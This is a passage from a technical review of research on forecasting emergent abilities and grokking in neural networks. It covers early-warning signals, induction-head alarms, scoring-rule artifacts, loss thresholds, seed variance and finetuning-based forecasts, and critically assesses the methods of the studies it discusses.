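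"Memorised" also has a weaker meaning here. OLMoE saw most of its training text about once, so its loss on a text could be low before it had read that text. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work might have counted this as generalisation.

Some of the sharpness comes from how the benchmark questions were grouped. Each group contained the questions that the model answered correctly every time from a particular checkpoint onward, and accuracy was plotted separately for each group. Because the questions were selected this way, each group will show a jump at its checkpoint even if the model's overall accuracy improved gradually.

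The study shows that a large model's internal organisation and benchmark scores can keep improving after its loss on particular texts has levelled off. To call this grokking in the sense used for small networks, researchers would need evidence that the model first relied on stored answers and later computed them, as Nanda and colleagues found for modular addition.

### Warning signals for grokking

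In small networks that grok, test accuracy stays flat for thousands of steps, which leaves plenty of time for a warning. Notsawo and colleagues (2023) studied early loss oscillations, which predict whether the jump will come but not when, so they have no lead time to compare with other signals. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* uses the oscillations as one of its baselines.

The *commutator defect*, which *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* tests, depends on the order in which a network learns from its examples. Take two random batches of training examples, A and B. Starting from the same weights, make one copy of the network that trains on A and then B, and another that trains on B and then A. The defect is the distance between the two sets of weights, scaled by the sizes of the steps:

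D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖η·g_A‖ · ‖η·g_B‖)

θ_AB and θ_BA are the two sets of weights, η is the step size, and g_A and g_B are the gradients, which give the direction and steepness of each correction. If the slope of the loss were the same everywhere nearby, the order would make no difference and D would be zero. A large D means that one step changes what the next step will do. The alarm goes off when the median of five measurements exceeds both 20 and ten times its initial level.

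The paper tests this alarm on two tasks. One, called SCAN, requires turning commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The other requires tracking how deeply brackets are nested, after training on only 50 sequences. The alarm preceded grokking in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked and in all 15 bracket runs. For SCAN, the lead time followed the fitted formula

lead time = 0.149 · (grokking time)^1.18

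By this formula, a run that groks at step 1,700 gives about 970 steps of warning, which is 57% of the steps before grokking. Because the exponent is above 1, this share should be larger in slower runs, and in the slowest ones it was 90 to 97%.

Long warnings of this kind are little help in predicting when the jump will come. An alarm that went off at step 700 in every run, whatever happened later, would also give proportionally longer warnings in slower runs. An observer has to infer the grokking time from the alarm, and the SCAN formula often doesn't allow this. It puts the alarm near step 2,200 both for a run that groks at step 10,000 and for one that groks at step 20,000. Knowing the learning rate would help to tell them apart, since the researcher varied the speed mostly by changing it. For the slowest run, which grokked around step 115,000, the formula gives a lead of about 140,000 steps,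 which is longer than the run.

The defect seems to be connected to grokking itself. Strengthening the effect during training made grokking happen about 32% sooner on SCAN and 50% sooner on brackets, but made no difference on modular arithmetic. Suppressing the associated weight changes delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks.

Another proposed signal measures how a network spreads information across its internal dimensions. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97. They recorded the 128 numbers that the network passes to its output layer for each question, and calculated how much these vary across questions in each of 128 independent directions. If p_k is the share of the variation in direction k, the *spectral entropy* is

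H = −(Σ p_k · ln p_k) / ln 128

H is 1 if the variation is equal in all directions and 0 if it lies in only one. A network that computes its answers using a few waves, as Nanda and colleagues' did, needs only a few directions, so H should fall as the generalising circuit forms. In five runs, H fell as the waves became more prominent.

In ten other runs, H fell from about 0.78 to an average of 0.609 by the time the network grokked, which took 14,360 steps on average. The researchers fitted a formula for the remaining time:

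remaining steps = 245,000 · (H − 0.609)^1.65

The formula predicts about 4,700 remaining steps at H = 0.70 and about 1,300 at H = 0.65. It explained 54% of the variation in remaining time (R² = 0.543), and its 95% interval for a single run is about ±6,000 steps.

Truong and colleagues report two lead times that differ by a factor of twelve. A sudden drop in H, by more than 0.05 within 1,000 steps, came 1,020 steps before grokking on average, or about 7% of the run. The longer lead time, 12,370 steps, is the average time from the formula's first forecast within 20% of the right answer to grokking. Nobody watching the run could tell that a forecast was that accurate, because its accuracy depends on when the network eventually groks. At the average starting value of 0.78, the formula gives about 13,300 steps. That is close to the average grokking time, so an early forecast may be little better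 than assuming that the new run will resemble past ones. The comparison with six other predictors doesn't rule this out, because none of them was simply the average grokking time minus the steps already taken.

The same caution applies to the reported forecasting error of about 3 to 4%, because Truong and colleagues measured it just before each run grokked, when there was hardly anything left to predict.

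They also tested whether the fall in entropy matters. At every step they mixed 10% of another example's internal signal into each example, which kept entropy from falling as usual. Grokking came 5,020 steps later on average, and 8,304 steps later when they also held the weight norm to its usual course. However, mixing blurs the information the network needs for its answers, and might slow learning for that reason alone.

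In simple networks without attention, H collapsed but the networks never grokked, so predicting grokking from the collapse would have been wrong every time. Truong and colleagues therefore call the collapse necessary but not sufficient for grokking in their setting.

### Forecasts for individual runs

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a July 2026 preprint by Gunner Levi Howe, applies a stricter test to such signals. A signal passes only if it gives a time and an error range for the jump, and produces no forecast in runs where the ability never appears.

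Howe began with 466 grokking runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digits. One forecaster, which combined several measurements, gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on handwritten digits. It lost most of that warning on runs with altered training, in which the weight norm no longer indicated how close the network was to generalising. Another signal, which needed no knowledge of the task, had given 34,200 steps of warning but failed on new runs, because it had mostly been detecting the altered training rather than the approach of grokking.

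Howe then studied induction heads in 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. The models learned an artificial language in which each token influenced the next and some passages were repeated at varying distances. Howe counted the induction ability as present once repetition lowered a model's loss by at least 2 units on two consecutive tests. This happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the seed.

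A previous-token head triggered the alarm when it reached a fixed strength. The runs triggered the alarm in nearly the same order as they gained the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the ability, or about 15% of the time the ability took to appear.

A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well, after Howe chose its threshold with hindsight to give it the best chance. But its median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run it triggered after the jump, so it was detecting the jump as it happened. The timing of small early improvements in copying had a correlation of −0.03 with the timing of the jump, so someone who watched only test scores would have learned almost nothing about which runs would jump early.

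Howe used 15 of the runs to set a forecast interval of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. This interval is much narrower than the 1,750 steps between the earliest and latest runs, so it adds information about individual seeds. Howe tested it on the other 15 runs, then fixed every number in the rule before training new networks under changed conditions. Each test also included networks that couldn't form the ability because their training text had no repetition or they had only one layer.

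| Test | Runs in which the ability arrived | Arrivals inside the interval | Runs with the ability blocked | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining seeds, same settings | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Wider networks, less repetition | 10 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| New artificial language | 10 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

There were no false alarms because the next token in this language depended only on the current one, so looking at the previous token was useless unless passages repeated. In the blocked runs without repetition, the previous-token head never formed.

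Howe therefore built a language in which the previous token did help to predict the next one, and again trained ten networks in which induction couldn't form. The alarm went off in all ten, between steps 650 and 4,400, because the previous-token head was useful for something other than induction. This 100% false-alarm rate is probably the more relevant result for real language models. In ordinary text, two words usually predict the next word better than one does, so previous-token heads are useful whether or not induction follows.

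A combined rule that Howe had specified in advance corrected this problem. It gave an alarm only when the previous-token head and a partial improvement in copying were both present at the same test. The rule gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs and put the ten successful runs in the correct order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. But with only ten blocked runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 26%.

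Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between alarm and jump, so a fixed interval of 825 to 1,125 steps would also have failed. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm usually came about 84% of the way to the jump. Under the new rule, the jump should come at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time, and it did in all five runs of a further blind test with a new learning rate.

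This rule still works when the speed of training changes, but it is much less precise. A narrower forecast holds only for familiar settings. If the alarm comes at step 5,500, the rule's interval runs from about step 6,100 to step 7,500, which is nearly as wide as the whole spread among the original 30 runs. Howe doesn't know why the alarm comes at this fraction, but suggests that the different things the network has to learn may compete for its training updates.

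Howe is the preprint's only author and designed, ran and scored the blind tests. The records showing when each rule was fixed are in Howe's public code repository, not with an independent registry. The fleet networks have two layers, and the whole project ran on a single consumer graphics card, so others can repeat the work with little computing power. A replication by another group, especially one that designed its own blocked runs, would add more than further tests by Howe.

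Howe ran a partial check on published checkpoints of larger models, covering five versions of Pythia and two generations of OLMo, another open family. In all of them, the previous-token head formed before the ability to copy. OLMo-2 had a clear previous-token head after 1 billion tokens, when it couldn't yet copy at all. This agrees with the order of stages in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*.

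It is easier to confirm that a measurement changes before a jump than to forecast the jump from it. None of the five Pythia models had acquired induction at the 1.07-billion-token checkpoint, and all of them had by the next one, at about 2.1 billion. They may have acquired it at considerably different times between the two. With so few checkpoints and only one run for each model, the Pythia data can't show whether the earlier measurement would have predicted which run acquired induction early.

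Induction can also fade after it has formed. In the smallest Pythia model, the score of the best induction head fell from 0.93 to 0.36 later in training. A developer who stopped measuring once the ability appeared would have missed the decline.

### Abilities without a known precursor

Howe could choose the previous-token head as a warning sign because earlier research had shown that induction depends on it. The progress measures for modular addition likewise came after Nanda and colleagues had worked out the algorithm that the trained model uses. Nobody has a comparable description of most abilities of large language models, so a developer who wanted to forecast skill at finding software flaws, for example, wouldn't know which internal component to watch.

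The commutator defect and spectral entropy avoid this problem, since both can be computed without knowing how the network solves its task. But researchers tested them on small networks with settings known to produce grokking, so a new ability was already likely to appear. Both signals also describe the network as a whole. If a small network is learning only one task, a change in either signal must concern that task, but in a language model learning many skills at once, the same change wouldn't show which skill was about to appear or whether that skill mattered.

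Setting a threshold is another obstacle. The spectral entropy threshold of 0.609 came from networks that had already grokked, and it rose to 0.655 when Truong and colleagues trained networks to combine permutations of five objects. To set a threshold for a new ability, a developer would need past runs in which that ability had appeared.

A developer of a very large model usually has only one full-size run, with no repeats from other seeds and no matching run in which the ability can't form. Howe suggests creating matching runs by removing the training data that the ability depends on or by changing the network's design. This was easy for induction, which depends on repetition, because a program can generate text without repetition. For an ability such as deceiving a user or planning a long task, a developer would first have to find out which training data it comes from.

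## Comparisons across model sizes: metrics, loss thresholds and luck

A developer who can't afford to repeat a full-size run can still compare it with smaller models. Most of the evidence for emergent abilities comes from such comparisons, usually with a single model at each size. Researchers have offered four explanations for the jumps in scores. The scoring rule may make steady improvement look like a jump. Size may be the wrong quantity to plot the scores against. Gains on some questions may cancel losses on others. The single model at each size may also have scored unusually well or badly by chance.

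### Steady improvement under a strict score

Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
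| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

If a ten-token answer is marked correct only when every token is right, and errors are independent, raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 removes an average of three errors per answer but adds only 11 points to the score, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 removes half an error and adds 25 points. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many reported jumps arise this way.

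In their model, the loss per token falls as a power of the number of weights N, so ℓ = (c/N)^a. The chance of getting one token right is e^−ℓ, and for an answer of K tokens

accuracy ≈ e^(−K·ℓ) = exp(−K·(c/N)^a)

Accuracy on a K-token answer reaches 50% when the loss per token, ℓ, has fallen to 0.69/K, so the jump in accuracy occurs in larger models when answers are longer. If a tenfold increase in model size halves the loss, doubling the answer's length means the jump occurs in a model ten times as large. The average number of wrong tokens, about K·(1 − e^−ℓ), falls gradually as models grow.

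Small tests make the jump look sharper. A model whose true accuracy is 0.1% will get every question wrong on a 100-question test about nine times in ten, and so seem unable to do the task at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested these ideas on four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion weights. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Scores on answers of four or five digits jumped with model size when every digit had to be right. The researchers then scored the same outputs by *token edit distance*, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an answer, and the improvement became gradual. With more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance when every digit had to be right. But the researchers tested only four sizes, and the largest model was 26 times bigger than the next, so a steep rise between those two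 could look gradual under any scoring rule.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. Jason Wei had listed the emergent abilities on these tests, and over 92% of them appeared under one of two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model rates the correct option as most likely. This share would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two rules, because widely used rules will account for many jumps anyway. Some jumps may also be due to chance, since about 220 tasks, 40 scoring rules and 10 model families give nearly 90,000 combinations to search (the paper gives a total nearer a million).

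Nobody had reported such jumps in image models, so Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced some. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the images reconstructed to within a fixed error, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got similar jumps with networks that classify handwritten characters when they gave credit only if a network classified several images in a row correctly. These results show that a scoring rule can produce a jump, but not that scoring rules produced the jumps reported in language models.

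The mathematical model also assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is untrue. An AI model that gets every token right in half its answers and every token wrong in the other half has a per-token accuracy of 0.5, but its strict score is 50%, not the 0.1% expected if errors were independent. So a forecaster can't calculate the strict score from the average error alone.

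The practical advice is to extrapolate a gradual measure and then convert the result into the score that matters. The conversion is often unavoidable because a partly correct answer can be useless, as with a bank account number that has nine of its ten digits right. A news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI covered the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". They claim much less, writing that language models may well have emergent abilities and that only some of the reported ones appear to be mirages.

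### Plotting scores against pretraining loss

Wei and colleagues defined emergent abilities by model size, but size is a poor measure of how much a model has learned. A small model trained on a lot of text can have a lower pretraining loss than a large one trained on little. Du, Zeng and colleagues therefore plotted scores against loss in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024).

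The researchers trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Three had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights and were each trained on between 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. The researchers tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. The other 28 models had up to 6 billion weights and were trained on at most 500 billion tokens.

On all 12 tests, plotting score against loss put models of different sizes on one curve, so a small model and a large one with the same loss got about the same score. When the researchers plotted the scores against training compute instead, the different sizes fell on separate curves on most tests. This supports the suggestion that small models may lack an ability only because their training ended too soon.

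On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, where a model typically gives the right next token a probability of 11%. Those four were MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each; its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval; GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems; and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Beyond the threshold, scores rose gradually, with no sudden jump.

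To check whether strict scoring caused the bend, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. One was the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which stayed flat down to the same threshold. The other was the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the truth, summed over the options:

Brier score = average of Σ (yⱼ − pⱼ)²

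Here yⱼ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest, and pⱼ is the probability the model gives to option j. Lower values are better.

Du and colleagues argue that the improvement in Brier score before the threshold wasn't progress on the task. A model that always chooses option A with certainty scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, which averages 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, half as much, but neither model's answers depend on the question. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model is doing better than guessing, and the models' scores fell below that level only after their loss fell below 2.2.

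Du and colleagues make the same objection to one of Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, in which switching to the Brier score removed the jumps in performance of LaMDA, a family of Google models, on four BIG-Bench tasks. They estimate that only the largest LaMDA model did better than chance on those tasks, but this depends on their guess that the published scores had been divided by the number of options.

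Du and colleagues' case is weaker for GSM8K. They rescored only the multiple-choice tests, and a GSM8K answer counts only if the final number is right after several steps of reasoning, so strict scoring may still explain the flat part of that curve. The evidence that the threshold is the same at every size is also weaker than the number of models suggests, because the 28 smaller models all scored close to chance on the four tests and only three training runs crossed the threshold.

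A forecaster who knows the threshold can translate it into a model size. For a fixed amount of training text, Du and colleagues use the scaling law L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model was. If the ability appears at a loss of η, it appears at

N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

The forecast model size is sensitive to small errors in the loss threshold. With invented values of α = 0.3 and L∞ = 1.7, a threshold of 2.2 gives a size of about 10·N₀. A threshold of 2.15 gives about 14·N₀, so lowering the threshold by 0.05 raises the forecast size by 42%.

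The threshold of 2.2 is also specific to one mixture of text and one way of splitting it into tokens. Du and colleagues warn against comparing losses between models trained on different text, and suggest measuring every model's loss on the same documents instead. More importantly, they could identify the threshold only because some of their models had crossed it. They leave open whether larger models have further thresholds.

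### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

An average score can stay flat because its parts are moving in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 published models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. They estimated by eye that the jump in performance occurs at about 3·10²² operations of training compute. They sorted the questions into ten groups by how well the models below that point answered them.

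The score for each answer is −(1 − p)², where p is the model's probability for the correct option after rescaling so that the probabilities of all the options add up to 1. Putting all the probability on the correct option scores 0, and an even guess among four options scores about −0.56.

Scores on the easiest questions rose with compute, fell, and then rose again, while scores on the hardest questions fell before rising. At compute levels below the jump, these changes roughly offset each other, so the average hardly changed. The jump began about where scores on the easy questions started rising again, and after that point scores on both groups were improving.

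Two questions show the pattern in Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million and 1 billion weights. On a question about which of four foods comes from cacao seeds, the probability the models gave to chocolate rose from 37% to 71%, then fell to 32% as model size increased. On a question about what changes when light reflects from a smooth surface, the probability they gave to the correct option, "None of these", fell from 11% to 2%, then rose to 18%.

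Wu and Lo suggest that hard questions contain a distraction that models have to learn to ignore. One question asks where heat *doesn't* flow under the second law of thermodynamics. Models below the jump gave 29% on average to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the "doesn't", and only 18% to the correct option. A model that understands everything except the negation therefore does worse than one that understands nothing and guesses evenly.

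For the easy questions, they point to double descent, which produces similar curves. But in double descent, test error peaks where a model can only just fit its training data. Du and colleagues note that language models usually underfit their training text overall, so these models are unlikely to be near such a peak.

The sorting may have produced part of the pattern. The easiest group includes a question on what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935, and a very small model is unlikely to have learned the answer. The question may count as easy only because the small models' guesses happened to favour the right option. Larger models that guess differently would then do worse on the easy group and better on the hard one, even if they had learned nothing. Sorting the questions with one set of models and plotting another would show how much of the pattern comes from the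 sorting. Wu and Lo found opposite trends on six tests with a jump but none on three tests without one, which counts against this explanation.

The choice of score matters here too. When Wu and Lo scored three tests by the raw probability of the correct answer, the decline on hard questions disappeared from two of them, and those two improved without a jump. When they rescaled the probability, the jump disappeared only from a test of questions in Persian and remained for MMLU and arithmetic.

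Wu and Lo turned their observation into a forecasting method, which they call Slice-and-Sandwich:

1. Divide the questions into easy, medium and hard, using only models below the jump.
2. Fit a polynomial of degree 5 to the easy group's scores and one of degree 2 to the hard group's, both as functions of the logarithm of compute.
3. Extend both curves beyond the jump and average them.
4. Convert the result into accuracy, using a straight line fitted to the smaller models.

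On MMLU, the method predicted the rise, but an S-shaped curve fitted directly to accuracy missed it. On arithmetic, the S-shaped curve did fairly well but missed the acceleration.

These weren't true forecasts, because Wu and Lo already knew where the jump was and used it to decide which models to include. When they set the cutoff at about 2·10²² operations instead of 3·10²², the MMLU forecast with the degree-5 curve failed. Other higher-degree polynomials also forecast badly. Much of the predicted rise can come from the shape of the curve, since a parabola fitted to scores that fall and level off must eventually rise even if the models don't improve.

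### Training the same model many times

A single model at each size can't show how much of its score was luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, a paper first posted in 2025, trained the same models over and over with different random seeds. They used four tasks:

- **Counting.** Small transformers wrote out all the numbers between two given ones. They trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and had to produce 60. There were 250 seeds for each size.
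- **Addition.** Transformers trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and had to add numbers of 40 digits. They wrote the answers backwards, with hints marking the position of each digit. There were 200 seeds for each size.
- **MMLU.** The researchers took two published models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, and replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights. They then trained the whole model again on news text mixed with MMLU questions, with 80 random restarts per mixture (an appendix gives 20 for the larger model).
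- **Turning statements into questions.** Transformers with three to six layers learned from artificial English sentences, with 80 seeds per setting.

Every network of the smallest size failed on 40 digits. At many larger sizes, the results formed two clusters, networks that mostly failed and networks that mostly succeeded. A larger share of the networks succeeded as size increased, so average accuracy rose fairly smoothly, while the most common result jumped from mostly failing to mostly succeeding.

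On the counting task, the results labelled seed 93 jump sharply as model size increases, while those labelled seed 205 form an almost straight line. Zhao and colleagues picked these as the extremes among 250 seeds. Each curve is a series of independent draws because, as they also point out, networks of different sizes have different numbers of weights, so sharing a seed doesn't meaningfully connect them.

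Suppose, for example, that the chance of success rises steadily across five model sizes, from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and a researcher trains one model at each size. In about 57% of such series, every model up to some size fails and every larger one succeeds, which looks like a sudden jump. The jump can come after any of the first four sizes. In another 41%, at least one model fails after a smaller one has succeeded.

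Some size thresholds remain even after accounting for luck. In the addition task, networks first succeeded when depth increased from two layers to three, or width from one attention head to two, and the results immediately split into clusters. One-layer networks never learned to count beyond their training length, however wide they were. Zhao and colleagues take the size at which the clusters appear as the minimum capacity for the task, and it was well below the size at which most networks succeeded. They cite work by Snell and colleagues in which finetuning, or further training on the task itself, made abilities appear in smaller models. This also suggests that small models can have the capacity for an ability they don't show.

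Averages can also mislead in the other direction. On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then recovered as the networks got wider. It fell because a smaller share of networks succeeded, while those that did succeed kept improving with width. A researcher who trained only one network per width might have concluded that extra width harms the ability itself.

The clusters also appeared with continuous scoring. For addition, Zhao and colleagues took the loss on the worst token of each answer, averaged it over all answers, and still found two groups. They chose the worst token because errors are so rare that an average over all tokens would hide them. Schaeffer and colleagues could reply that this measure is still harsh, though continuous. For MMLU, the ordinary loss on the answers also formed separate clusters, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001).

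The clusters of scores in the MMLU experiment differ mostly in whether a model answers in the right format, so the experiment measures knowledge less than its name suggests. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training data, most of the smaller models scored near zero because they didn't give a valid option. At 10%, some still scored near zero and others reached 25%, the score expected from guessing, or more. Above 20%, every run reached roughly 25%. The larger model reached that level reliably with 10%. The randomised output layer probably made it harder to learn the format, since ordinary training never wipes out what a model has learned about producing text.

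The sentence task is more clearly connected to circuit competition. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, English moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, which gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and gives nonsense here. Both rules fit every question in the training data, so networks may learn either, and the test sentences show which one they learned.

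With a training mixture that favoured the correct rule, three-layer networks scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored zero. More capacity made the networks apply one rule more consistently, even when it was the wrong one. This resembles the competition in Varma and colleagues' theory, except that here the correct rule competes with a wrong general rule rather than with memorised answers.

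In the plain-language summary of *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, the researchers warn against judging what models of a given size can do from a single model. They have demonstrated the problem only in models of up to 1.5 billion weights, and in the larger of these only by randomising the last layers. Nobody knows how widely the largest models would vary if developers trained each of them 80 times. In most of these experiments larger models were more reliable, so luck should matter most for abilities that a model is only just large enough to learn, which are also the ones forecasters most want to know about.

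### Which explanations fit together

Different jumps may have different causes, and one jump may have several. The sharpest disagreement is over whether jumps still appear under continuous scoring. In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, the jumps for exact arithmetic answers largely disappeared. On MMLU, the other three groups all found a sudden change or a split with continuous measures, but they weren't all looking at the same change. Zhao and colleagues' models mostly moved from invalid answers to guessing, while Du and colleagues' models started at guessing and improved.

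Du and colleagues' curves could have been flat above a loss of 2.2 because changes on easy and hard questions cancelled out. They averaged the probability of the correct answer over all questions, which would hide opposite changes. Dividing their questions by difficulty would test this better than comparing 56 models from many developers, because Du and colleagues' models share the same training text and design.

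Differences due to luck are harder to reconcile with the claim that loss determines performance. In Zhao and colleagues' language-model runs, the training loss varied smoothly around one typical value, while the test results split into clusters. Models with nearly the same loss can therefore differ in whether they have an ability. Du and colleagues had only one run for each of the three sizes that crossed the threshold, too few to show such a split. Both findings can hold if loss determines only how likely a model is to have the ability.

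A forecaster can try three of the remedies on existing models: rescoring answers, plotting scores against loss, and dividing the questions. Allowing for luck requires training more models. The forecaster would estimate the share of successful runs at several small sizes, and extrapolate that share and the successful runs' scores separately. The forecast might then be a 50% chance that the next model has the ability and an accuracy of about 80% if it does.

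Such a forecast needs many runs. If 4 of 20 seeds succeed, the true success rate could be anywhere between about 6% and 44%. With 40 successes out of 200, the range narrows to between 15% and 26%. One full-size run can't show whether a forecast of 50% was right. Every run below the minimum capacity fails, so if all the small models are below it, the forecaster has no trend to extrapolate.

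## Forecasting an ability before any model shows it

When every available model scores at chance on a test, a graph of their scores is flat and doesn't show where it will start to rise. Researchers have tried to solve this problem by making the test easier until weak models pass some of it. They finetune the models on the task, let them try thousands of times, or show them part of the solution. Then they work out how scores on the easier version relate to scores on the original.

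### Finetuning weak models on the task

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, try to predict where a score will leave chance, using only models that are still there. Like Du and colleagues, they plot scores against pretraining loss, and they describe the curve as a bent line:

score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's loss, and E is the point of emergence, the loss at which the score starts to rise. B is the score before that point, and A is the slope after it.

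Finetuned models follow a similar bent line, but theirs turns upwards at a higher loss, so weaker models can already do part of the task. More finetuning examples move the bend to weaker models still. Snell and colleagues fitted this shift with the formula

E(D) = k·log(D)^α + C

where D is the number of finetuning examples and k, α and C are fitted constants. For the forecast, they set D to the number of worked examples in an ordinary prompt, such as five. This treats reading five examples as equivalent to training on five, but the forecasts changed little when they used one example or twice as many instead.

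As an illustration with invented numbers, let k = 0.01, α = 2 and C = 1.8, using natural logarithms. Each test question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Beyond the bend, the score rises by 50 percentage points for each unit that the loss falls.

| Examples (D) | Point of emergence E(D) | Score of a model with a loss of 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.53 | 46% |
| 500 | 2.19 | 29% |
| 50 | 1.95 | 25% |
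| 5 | 1.83 | 25% |

If the best available model has a loss of 2.1, it needs at least about 240 examples to beat chance. The forecaster has to extrapolate from there down to five examples, where the formula puts the point of emergence at a loss of 1.83. A formula with α = 1 could give the same values at 500 and 5,000 examples but put the point of emergence at 1.51. That difference of 0.32 is larger than the drop in loss between the 7-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight models in Meta's LLaMA 2 family, which was about 0.25.

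Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, an openly available family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights. They used four benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K (math word problems), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). The 3-billion model scored at or near chance on all four throughout its training, while the two larger models eventually rose above that level. They finetuned six to nine checkpoints of the 3-billion model on different amounts of data, fitted the formula to the results, and compared its forecast with the larger models' scores.

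| Test | Forecast loss | Actual loss | 90% interval of the forecast | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 1.825–1.869 | 4.3 times the compute |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 1.813–2.003 | 3.9 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.781–1.843 | 1.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 1.712–1.804 | 2.3 times |

All four forecasts came within 0.1 nats of the actual value, which was the researchers' criterion for success. A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. The criterion is fairly generous, since 0.1 nats is the gap between the LLaMA 2 models with 13 and 34 billion weights. Two of the four forecast intervals did not contain the actual value, although the actual values are also estimates, fitted to noisy scores.

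The last column shows how far ahead the method worked. Snell and colleagues left out the latest checkpoints until the forecast failed, then compared the compute used for the earliest successful forecast with that of the first model to score above chance. On GSM8K, one forecast failed between two that succeeded, so the figure for that benchmark is a best case.

Some forecasts were badly wrong. On CommonsenseQA, dropping only the last checkpoint raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985 nats, nearly four times the gap between the smallest and largest LLaMA 2 models. Using only one of the two random samples drawn at each amount of finetuning data raised the error on the same test even more. A forecaster might recognise an error that large as absurd but miss an error of 0.2 nats.

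Snell and colleagues also made a forecast they couldn't check. On APPS, a set of hard programming problems, the LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights solved at most 0.16% on the first try. Finetuning again moved the bend to weaker models. The formula predicted that the ability would emerge at a loss about 0.15 nats below the largest model's, which corresponds to about 325 billion weights under a scaling law. Two ways of estimating the uncertainty gave ranges of 244 to 509 billion and 225 to 830 billion. Both ranges treat the scaling law as exact, although the researchers fitted it to just four losses read off a published graph.

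To use the method, a developer has to know which ability to look for and have training examples of it. The method predicts the loss at which the ability should appear, so the developer also needs a reliable forecast of the future model's loss. Snell and colleagues expect finetuning to work less well for abilities that combine many skills, such as acting as an autonomous agent.

It is unclear why finetuning moves the bend. It may speed up a change inside the model or bring out something already there. On MMLU, finetuning moved the bend about as far when the change to each weight matrix was built from just two lists of numbers as when all the weights could change freely. Optimising the prompt without changing the weights didn't move it. Such a small update leaves little room to build an ability from nothing, which is indirect evidence that much of the ability was there before finetuning.

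### Counting rare successes

Very low success rates usually show up as zero on an ordinary test. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measures them with a procedure called *PassUntil*. The model keeps trying a problem until it has produced r correct answers. If that took K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. The researchers usually set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after at most 100,000 attempts.

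One way to estimate a model's success rate is to sample until it has succeeded r times, then divide r by the number of attempts, K. This estimate is too high on average because sampling always stops at a success. If the true rate is one in a thousand, the estimate averages about seven in a thousand with r = 1 and about twice the true rate with r = 2. When r is at least 2, dividing r − 1 by K − 1 instead removes the bias.

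To extrapolate, Hu and colleagues assume the same kind of formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used for exact-match scores. The success rate is p = exp(−c·N^−α) for a model with N weights, and taking logarithms twice gives a straight line:

ln(−ln p) = ln c − α·ln N

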